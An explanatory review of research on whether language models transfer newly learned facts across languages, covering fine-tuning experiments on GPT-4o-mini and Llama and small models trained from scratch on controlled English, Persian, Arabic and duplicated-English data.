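Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a model can translate an answer in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it must first retrieve the answer, and the question in Zulu may not trigger that retrieval. This can happen even in a model with many language-independent features, because training only on English pairs can attach the answers to English-specific ones.

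### Dates, guesses and learned habits

In the published list of questions, 24 of the 100 answers are years, such as 2040 for when humans first lived on Mars. Years are written the same way in English and Zulu, so a model that transferred only dates could score up to 24%, more than GPT-4o-mini's 19%. Wang and colleagues do not report results for date questions separately. If those questions transferred no better than the rest, only about five of the 19 correct Zulu answers would be years, but all 19 could be.

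Some of the years are easy to guess after training. Nine of the 24 are 2040, so a model that had learned only to answer "2040" to questions about future dates would score 9% on the whole test. Eight of the other answers begin with "smart", such as "smart sidewalks" and "smart grids", and a model could learn this style too.

The near-zero scores before training do not rule out guessing. The correct answer is English for the global language in 2030 and solar for the main energy source in 2040. GPT-4o-mini could surely have guessed a few answers like these, yet it scored 0% in English. It may have given long answers or declined to predict the future, and fine-tuning would then have taught it to give a short answer instead.

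A better baseline would be the score of a copy of the model trained on 100 different invented facts in the same style. If that copy scored 10% in Zulu on the original questions, only about 9 of the 19 points could be due to transfer.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to give a certain response without changing what it has stored about the subject. Another of the study's experiments shows how easily this could happen. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on wrong answers to the common-sense questions, such as that water turns into steam in the freezer and that the insect that makes honey is a pig. After one round of this training, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 40% in English and from 84% to about 5% in Turkmen.

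One pass through 50 examples probably taught the model to answer this kind of question wrongly, rather than erasing what it knew about ice. Similarly, the model might answer "genetic analytics" to a question about health in 2048 without connecting the phrase to anything else it knows. Researchers could check by asking about consequences, such as whether people in 2048 need to give a DNA sample to track their health. If the model could draw such conclusions in English but not in Danish, the short answer would have transferred without the fact behind it.

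OpenAI does not disclose how its service changes a model's weights, so a poor result could be due to the training method rather than to how the model represents languages. The Llama results help a little, because Wang and colleagues trained that model with a known method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer was again incomplete and weaker into low-resource languages. But OpenAI may well use something similar, so the Llama results don't show what full retraining would do. In their editing experiments, Ifergan and colleagues also found that the amount of transfer depends on the method, even when the facts are the same.

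### When two languages disagree

Wang and colleagues also trained the models on contradictory facts. In one case, the English data gave one answer to each question and the Turkmen data gave another. They then asked the questions in various languages to see which answer the model gave.

GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the English version 70.2% of the time on average, and 90% of the time in Danish. If the 90% covers all the Danish answers, it suggests that transfer from English to Danish was very good, in sharp contrast to Zulu. If the researchers left out answers that matched neither version, it shows only which of the two languages had more influence.

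The models showed this preference even when neither language was English, so it is weak evidence for an English pivot. The researchers paired each of the ten high-resource languages with each of the seven low-resource ones, giving 70 conflicts, 63 of them without English. Overall, the models' answers matched the high-resource version significantly more than half the time. The most likely reason is that the models learn faster in high-resource languages, so they had learned those facts more firmly by the end of training. A pivot could still contribute if the models convert French into an English-like form more reliably than they convert Turkmen.

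The wording of the answers may have added to the effect. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then a conflicting one, and in the published examples the high-resource language gets the original answer. The original is usually shorter, and GPT-4o-mini may also be more likely to produce it because GPT-4o wrote it first. Swapping the answers between the two languages would test this, but the paper does not mention a swap. Some of the conflicts are also slight. For example, a judge might accept "augmented reality glasses" and "augmented reality headsets" as the same answer.

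### What successful transfer rules out

If GPT-4o-mini answers a Danish question with a fact that it saw only in English training, it cannot have learned that fact from Danish text. This rules out separate copies of the fact learned in each language more firmly than ECLeKTic does, because the researchers invented the facts rather than relying on gaps in Wikipedia. This reasoning applies only to scores clearly above what a model could reach by guessing. The 97% score in English is easily high enough, but the 19% score in Zulu may not be.

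Successful transfer from English does not rule out an English pivot. Transfer between two other languages is more informative. The easy transfer between Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese is some evidence against a strict pivot, which should connect French to Spanish no better than it connects French to English. But the study used common words rather than unusual names, and common words often look alike in related languages, so this similarity could also explain the easy transfer.

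A shared alphabet is not enough for transfer. Zulu had poor results even though it uses the Latin alphabet, as English does. In ECLeKTic, facts transferred easily between Indonesian and other Latin-alphabet languages, possibly because many of those questions depend on names that keep their spelling. A shared alphabet helps much less when the answer is an ordinary phrase.

In a later version of the study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, Wang and colleagues looked into the causes of transfer. According to Microsoft's page for the study's code and data, *Linguistic Inequalities in New Knowledge Learning*, this version covers 19 languages and adds real medical facts that were new to the models. The researchers could predict transfer between languages with an average error under 5%, based on how closely related the languages are, how similar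 their grammar is, how far apart their speakers live, how much training text each has and how much vocabulary they share.

These predictions are very accurate, but we can't tell from them which cause matters most, because the causes tend to occur together. Spanish and Italian, for example, are related, have similar grammar, share a lot of vocabulary and are spoken in neighboring parts of Europe, so almost any of the explanations would predict good transfer between them.

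Peking University's *Assistant Professor Zhaoya Gong Publishes in PNAS* (2025) reports that new knowledge spreads more easily between two languages the more neurons they share. This finding is more relevant to Anthropic's suggestion, which assumed that internal overlap is linked to learning across languages. The evidence must come from open models, since outsiders cannot see the neurons of GPT-4o-mini. Both the overlap and the transfer could also result from large amounts of training text in the two languages. Changing the shared neurons and measuring the effect on transfer would be a stronger test. Microsoft's page mentions preliminary evidence that changing neurons can reduce the disparities between languages.

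### Facts that GPT-4o-mini learned in ordinary training

The gap between languages is not unique to fine-tuning. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions that were written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic and mostly concerned facts. They asked each question in its original language and in an English translation:

| Original language | Accuracy in the original | Accuracy in English | English, told to think in the original language |
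|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.7% | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| Korean | 69.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| Arabic | 79.9% | 74.7% | 75.5% |

As in MultiLoKo, the better scores in the original language suggest that some of the model's knowledge is tied to that language. Kang and Kim used Google Translate, so poor translations could explain some of the difference. Telling the model to think in the original language and answer in English recovered about 1 point at most.

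The losses of 5 to 8 points are much smaller than the drop from 97% to 19% in Zulu, but the two results are not directly comparable. A model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer, English text may cover many of the same facts, and English is a much easier target language than Zulu. Still, the comparison suggests that 1,200 small adjustments to a finished model may be a poor guide to what it can transfer after months of training on varied text. An article from ordinary training presents a fact in context, usually alongside related facts, which gives the model more ways to connect it to concepts it already has.

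### The models that outsiders can train

Anthropic based its prediction on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders seem never to have been able to fine-tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes how customers could train a private copy of the older Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out models from several developers. In December 2024, Anthropic announced a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Bedrock, but the model that customers could train on a stronger model's outputs was again Claude 3 Haiku.

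In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Anthropic model in the list of trainable models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The situation of the main candidates is as follows:

| Model | Fine-tuning by customers | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Active customers only, until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI removes it on January 14, 2027 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Apparently never | Anthropic retired it on February 19, 2026 |
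| Claude 3 Haiku | Through Bedrock, as of July 2026 | Anthropic retired it on April 20, 2026 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite, Lite, Micro and Pro | Through Bedrock, as of July 2026 | On Bedrock as of July 2026 |

The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and apply to the platforms Anthropic runs. Bedrock has its own dates, so a retired Claude model can remain available there longer. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them, and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

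Researchers who want to repeat the experiment on GPT-4o-mini have little time left. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Fine-tuned copies stop working when the original model is retired, so a copy trained on the last permitted day will work for about a week. Amazon's Nova models, which are also closed, may soon be more practical for new experiments like this.

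### When the tested model is not the model described

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku come from different companies, which trained them on different text and do not publish the details. Poor transfer into Zulu could mean that GPT-4o-mini has few features that work in both English and Zulu, or that it has many but fine-tuning did not attach the new facts to them. The first explanation is compatible with Anthropic's suggestion, which concerns models with a lot of sharing, but the second would count against it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is correct without access to the model's internal activity.

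Good transfer into Danish would be equally hard to apply to Haiku. It would show that a commercial model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another, which would make it more plausible that Haiku can too. But it would not show that shared features cause the transfer, because nobody has published how many features GPT-4o-mini shares between English and Danish.

The languages do not match either. Anthropic compared English, French and Chinese, all high-resource languages, so its overlap scores are not evidence about Zulu in any model. The fairest comparison from the GPT-4o-mini study would be transfer among those three languages. Chinese is especially useful because it shares neither an alphabet nor many word forms with the other two, although the 24 date questions would have to be left out.

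Using Llama 3.1 8B would avoid the mismatch, because researchers can fine-tune it on the invented facts and then look for shared features in the same copy. For each pair of languages, they could compare the feature overlap before training with the transfer score afterwards. The result would apply to a fairly small open model, but it would connect both parts of Anthropic's argument within a single model.

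## Small models trained on known facts in each language

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that is already trained, and outsiders rarely know what was in its training text. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose which facts that text includes in each language. Two groups did this with small models in September 2026. Oji and colleagues removed real facts from Persian training text, while Gaber and colleagues added invented facts and controlled how often each appeared in each language.

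### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on up to 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English to preserve what it had already learned. They then tested it on 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton.

The model could answer a Persian question correctly by using what it learned in English, by learning the fact from Persian text, or by guessing from a cue such as a name. To rule out learning from Persian, the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned Einstein or any of the other subjects, which removed 8.5% of the text. To limit guessing, they chose wrong options close to the right one. For a place of death, these could be other cities where the person lived late in life. To see whether English knowledge helped, they compared facts the model got right in English with facts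 it got wrong.

Each question had five options. The researchers put each option into five Persian sentences and counted the one with the highest average probability as the model's answer. Its accuracy in Persian was:

| Persian training text | Facts known in English | Facts not known in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| No sentences about the subjects | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| No sentences with both subject and answer | 48.9% | 30.1% |
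| Random sentences missing | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |

After Persian training without the subjects, the model did 15.5 points better on the facts it knew in English than on those it didn't. Part of this gap might exist because facts that a model knows in English are easier to guess in any language. The original model, which had no Persian training, had a gap of only 3.4 points. By a rough calculation, the extra 12 points are about twice their standard error, so they probably reflect real transfer.

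The amount of transfer was small. Suppose the model can use a share t of its English facts in Persian, and is right 24.4% of the time on the rest. Then:

t + 0.244 × (1 − t) = 0.399, so t = 21%

Some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses, which leave nothing to transfer. Allowing for them raises the estimate to about 27%.

Deleting a similar amount of random text, while keeping every sentence about the subjects and answers, did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the missing facts, not the smaller amount of text. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer was not enough to remove the facts, because the model still did fairly well on facts it did not know in English. It probably learned them from Persian passages that spread a fact over several sentences. ECLeKTic may have a similar problem, because it treats a missing Wikipedia article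 as a sign that a model has not read about a fact.

Deleting the subjects also removes the Persian spelling of their names, so the model may fail because it does not recognize who the question is about. To check this, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but not the fact. The score for facts known in English fell from 39.9% to 35.6%, but it rose from 35.7% to 39.5% when they phrased the test as questions and answers. Seeing the name in Persian had no consistent effect, although repetitive neutral sentences may be a poor way to learn a name.

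### Easy options and obscure subjects

When Oji and colleagues replaced the hard wrong options with ones drawn at random from answers to similar questions, the model's transfer score rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. The difference was much larger for the 114 facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. These facts had a transfer score of 25.0% with hard options and 55.2% with random ones, compared with 41.5% and 48.7% for the other facts. Even the model without Persian training scored 44.2% on the Persian-related facts with random options, so scores on that test mostly reflected guessing.

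The 25.0% score is also hard to interpret. With hard options, the model answered only 21.1% of the Persian-related questions correctly in English, close to the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. The score is therefore based on about 24 facts, most of which the model may not have known even in English.

The likely reason is that the English training text rarely mentioned these subjects. The typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times, compared with 196,000 times for the others. Across all the facts, those whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English barely transferred. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the transfer score was 46–51%. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the model trained without any Persian text about them scored 51%, compared with 82% for the model trained on the complete Persian text.

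A low transfer score on obscure facts may mean that the model learned them only weakly in the source language. A model can learn a fact well enough to pick the right option in English but not well enough to use it in Persian.

### Measuring what a foreign exposure is worth

Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, so that no model would already know them. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and added short texts that stated each fact in varied wording. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and different groups of facts covered every combination of English and Arabic counts. The researchers then asked the models four-option questions in both languages.

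They estimated the value of each exposure by fitting a straight line to the results:

accuracy in English = a + b × English exposures + c × Arabic exposures

score from Arabic to English = 100% × c ÷ b

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer in English as much as reading it in English does. A score of 0% means that it doesn't help at all. In a model with 360 million parameters, b was 0.00049 and c was 0.00000312, so:

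1,000 English exposures add 49 percentage points

1,000 Arabic exposures add 0.312 percentage points

score = 0.312 ÷ 49 = 0.64%

Averaged with the score in the opposite direction, this gives 0.9%. A similar model trained on English and Russian scored 1.9%.

The English–Arabic score was 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters, but size may not explain the difference. The smaller model's 95% interval, −5.5% to 7.4%, includes that score, and each score comes from a single training run. The straight line used to calculate these scores also fits the data poorly, because extra exposures help less once the model has seen a fact a few hundred times. With a curve that fits better, the score was 0.15% for the smaller model and 0.09% for the larger one. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve does not separate transfer cleanly from its other parameters. By either method, reading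 a fact in one language did little to improve answers in the other.

Adding Arabic made the smaller model slightly better at predicting English text than a model trained on the English half alone. Something useful evidently transferred between the languages, even though the invented facts did not. This is consistent with a model sharing concepts or general patterns across languages without sharing facts.

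Gaber and colleagues also trained a model to produce similar internal activity for matching English and Arabic passages. This raised the score only to 2.5%, an increase well within the noise. They paired passages by their position in translated documents, so many pairs may have matched poorly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that similar activity is enough to make facts available in both languages.

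### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in vocabulary, grammar and script, any of which could block transfer. Gaber and colleagues removed most of these differences by training models on two copies of English. The copies had the same words and grammar, but each token had a different number in each copy. The word "small" might be token 500 in the first copy and token 66,036 in the second, which makes the two tokens as unrelated to the model as "small" and 小.

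The researchers then varied how much the two tokens had in common. A model represents each token by an embedding whose numbers it adjusts during training. Tying half of an embedding means that half of the numbers for "small" are the same in both copies, and that training on either copy changes them. The results were:

| Link between the two copies | Score |
|---|---|
| None, 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
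| None, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| None, but identical text in both copies | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Equal embeddings at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

The small negative scores are noise, so there was no measurable transfer. Identical text did not help, so a model can be trained on the same sentences in two languages without connecting them. The high scores with tied embeddings show that the method can detect transfer. On a second set of facts, about people with common names, tying half of each embedding gave a lower score of 57.9%, so the exact score depends on the facts used.

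The model learned the two copies of English separately, but their internal structures were similar. Words had similar neighbors in both copies, and a single mathematical transformation could bring many matching words close together. The model had not learned this alignment, however. Without the transformation, the similarity of matching tokens was only 0.012, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is identical. The two copies resembled each other about as much as embeddings from separately trained models do. A researcher who compared only their overall structure could wrongly conclude that the model had unified the languages.

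*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) supports this result. It reports that small models keep their early learning in different languages almost entirely separate, and that in the worst case a model builds parallel representations of the same concept. Such a model would fail to share concepts as well as facts.

An older experiment ran nearly the same test with a real language. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024) taught the open model XGLM invented facts in English, German, Hindi or Hindi written in Latin letters, then asked about them in the other three. When the model had learned a fact in English, its German answer contradicted its English one 58.6% of the time. Between the two versions of Hindi, the rate was about 72%, almost as high as between English and Hindi. The model may have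 seen little Hindi in Latin letters before, which would make the test harder. But the result suggests that a model can fail to transfer facts between two scripts of the same language, even though Karne found many shared features in Serbian written in two alphabets.

### Shared letters or shared meanings

The experiment with two copies suggests that transfer depends on shared tokens, but what those tokens mean also matters. When Gaber and colleagues rewrote Arabic in Latin letters, so that it used the same tokens as English, the score was −0.3%. They then replaced each Arabic word with an English translation, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, and the score rose to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the English words no longer had the right meanings, the score fell to 3.0%. Translating Russian in the same way raised its score from 1.9% to 23.3%.

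This helps explain why script predicts transfer in ECLeKTic and in the editing experiments. Languages with the same alphabet often share names and related words, which give the model tokens with the same meaning in both. The languages need not share many distinct tokens. When the two copies of English shared only the most frequent 2% of their tokens, which made up about half of the running text, the score was already 59.9%.

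Transliteration alone doesn't fully test whether identical names would help, because Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, and an invented name converted letter by letter into the Latin alphabet will often differ from its English spelling. The result shows only that using the same letters is not enough. Even the translated Arabic remained far below 100%, so separate tokens are not the only obstacle. The dictionary was imperfect, and differences in grammar and word order may also matter.

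### When two languages merge

Some small models can recall in one language facts they learned in another. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on sentences about where and when people were born and died. The sentences were in two artificial languages that shared only the names, cities and years. All of the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

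To see what set the successful models apart, the researchers compared the internal activity just before each answer:

unification = average of (similarity between languages ÷ similarity within one language)

Across training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language, which is some of the best evidence for inferring shared representations from transfer. However, it describes activity while the model recalls a particular fact. Anthropic measured overlap while Haiku processed paragraphs that already contained the information.

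Blum and colleagues argue that a model keeps languages separate when it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts. This is more likely if the languages are easy to distinguish and if knowing the language helps predict the answer. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model can improve its early guesses by tracking the language. In line with this account, transfer between languages improved when the researchers made each answer equally common in both languages, even when no fact was stated in both. It also improved when they made the languages harder to distinguish.

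Nothing transferred between the two copies of English with identical text, even though the language did not help predict the answer. This is probably because the copies had no tokens in common, while the artificial languages shared their names and answers. Shared names may therefore provide the first link a model needs to merge two languages.

Transfer also varied with the kind of fact. One of the tiny models transferred years perfectly but not cities, although both looked the same in the two languages. Good transfer on date questions may not extend to other facts.

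### Equal competence without shared facts

These experiments show that a model can store separate copies of the same fact for different languages. Even if it is equally good at two languages and has similar representations of both, it may still have to learn each fact separately in each language.

Tests of agreement between languages would not reveal a lack of transfer. A model that Gaber and colleagues trained only on English reached about 96% accuracy on the invented facts after enough exposures. If a bilingual model did equally well in both languages, and its errors in one were independent of its errors in the other, it would score 92% on MultiLoKo's consistency measure without any transfer.

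The models may still share concepts across languages, such as a feature for spices that works in both English and Arabic. Gaber and colleagues did not test this because they examined embeddings, not middle-layer features.

### Why commercial models may differ

On ECLeKTic, the large closed models carried about two-thirds of their correct answers into other languages, so their transfer was far from zero. They may still store separate copies of many well-known facts.

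Size may not be the main difference. Increasing the number of parameters from 360 million to 7 billion did not improve transfer between the two copies of English. Yet on LiveCLKTBench, open models of about 7 billion parameters did transfer many new facts after training on documents in one language. Those models had already been trained for much longer in several languages, so they may have formed the necessary links before training on the new facts. Gaber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, was trained from scratch on 140 billion tokens. However, Blum and colleagues found that training their tiny models ten times as long did not improve transfer.

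The balance of languages in the training text may matter too. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) also trained models on copies of English with separate tokens. With equal amounts of two copies, training on one slightly hurt predictions in the other. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the model predicted the rarer copy as well as if it had seen about twice as much of it. Larger models benefited more. Many commercial models learn mostly from English, so experiments that split the text evenly may understate how much those models share across languages. But the benefit was much smaller for English and French and disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues also mostly measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they recalled facts.

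Commercial models are also trained on pages that mix languages, such as bilingual dictionaries and theses with abstracts in two languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed such pages, about 2% of the text, before training models with 1.35 billion parameters. Translation quality fell by 56%, but accuracy on questions across languages fell by about 10%. Those questions came with a passage that contained the answer, so they tested reading comprehension rather than recall. The experiment therefore does not show whether mixed pages help a model use a stored fact in another language.

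Gaber and colleagues tested the effect of mixing languages more directly by replacing random words with their translations during training. With frequent replacements, the score for the two copies of English rose to 71.8%, but the score for English and Arabic reached only 2.2%. Mixing can therefore connect two vocabularies when the languages are otherwise identical. Real bilingual pages provide whole translated sentences and explanations, which might work better than isolated words.

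Developers also train commercial models further to follow instructions and to reason in writing. This training could improve transfer between languages in the models' visible answers, even if a model still stores each fact in only one language.
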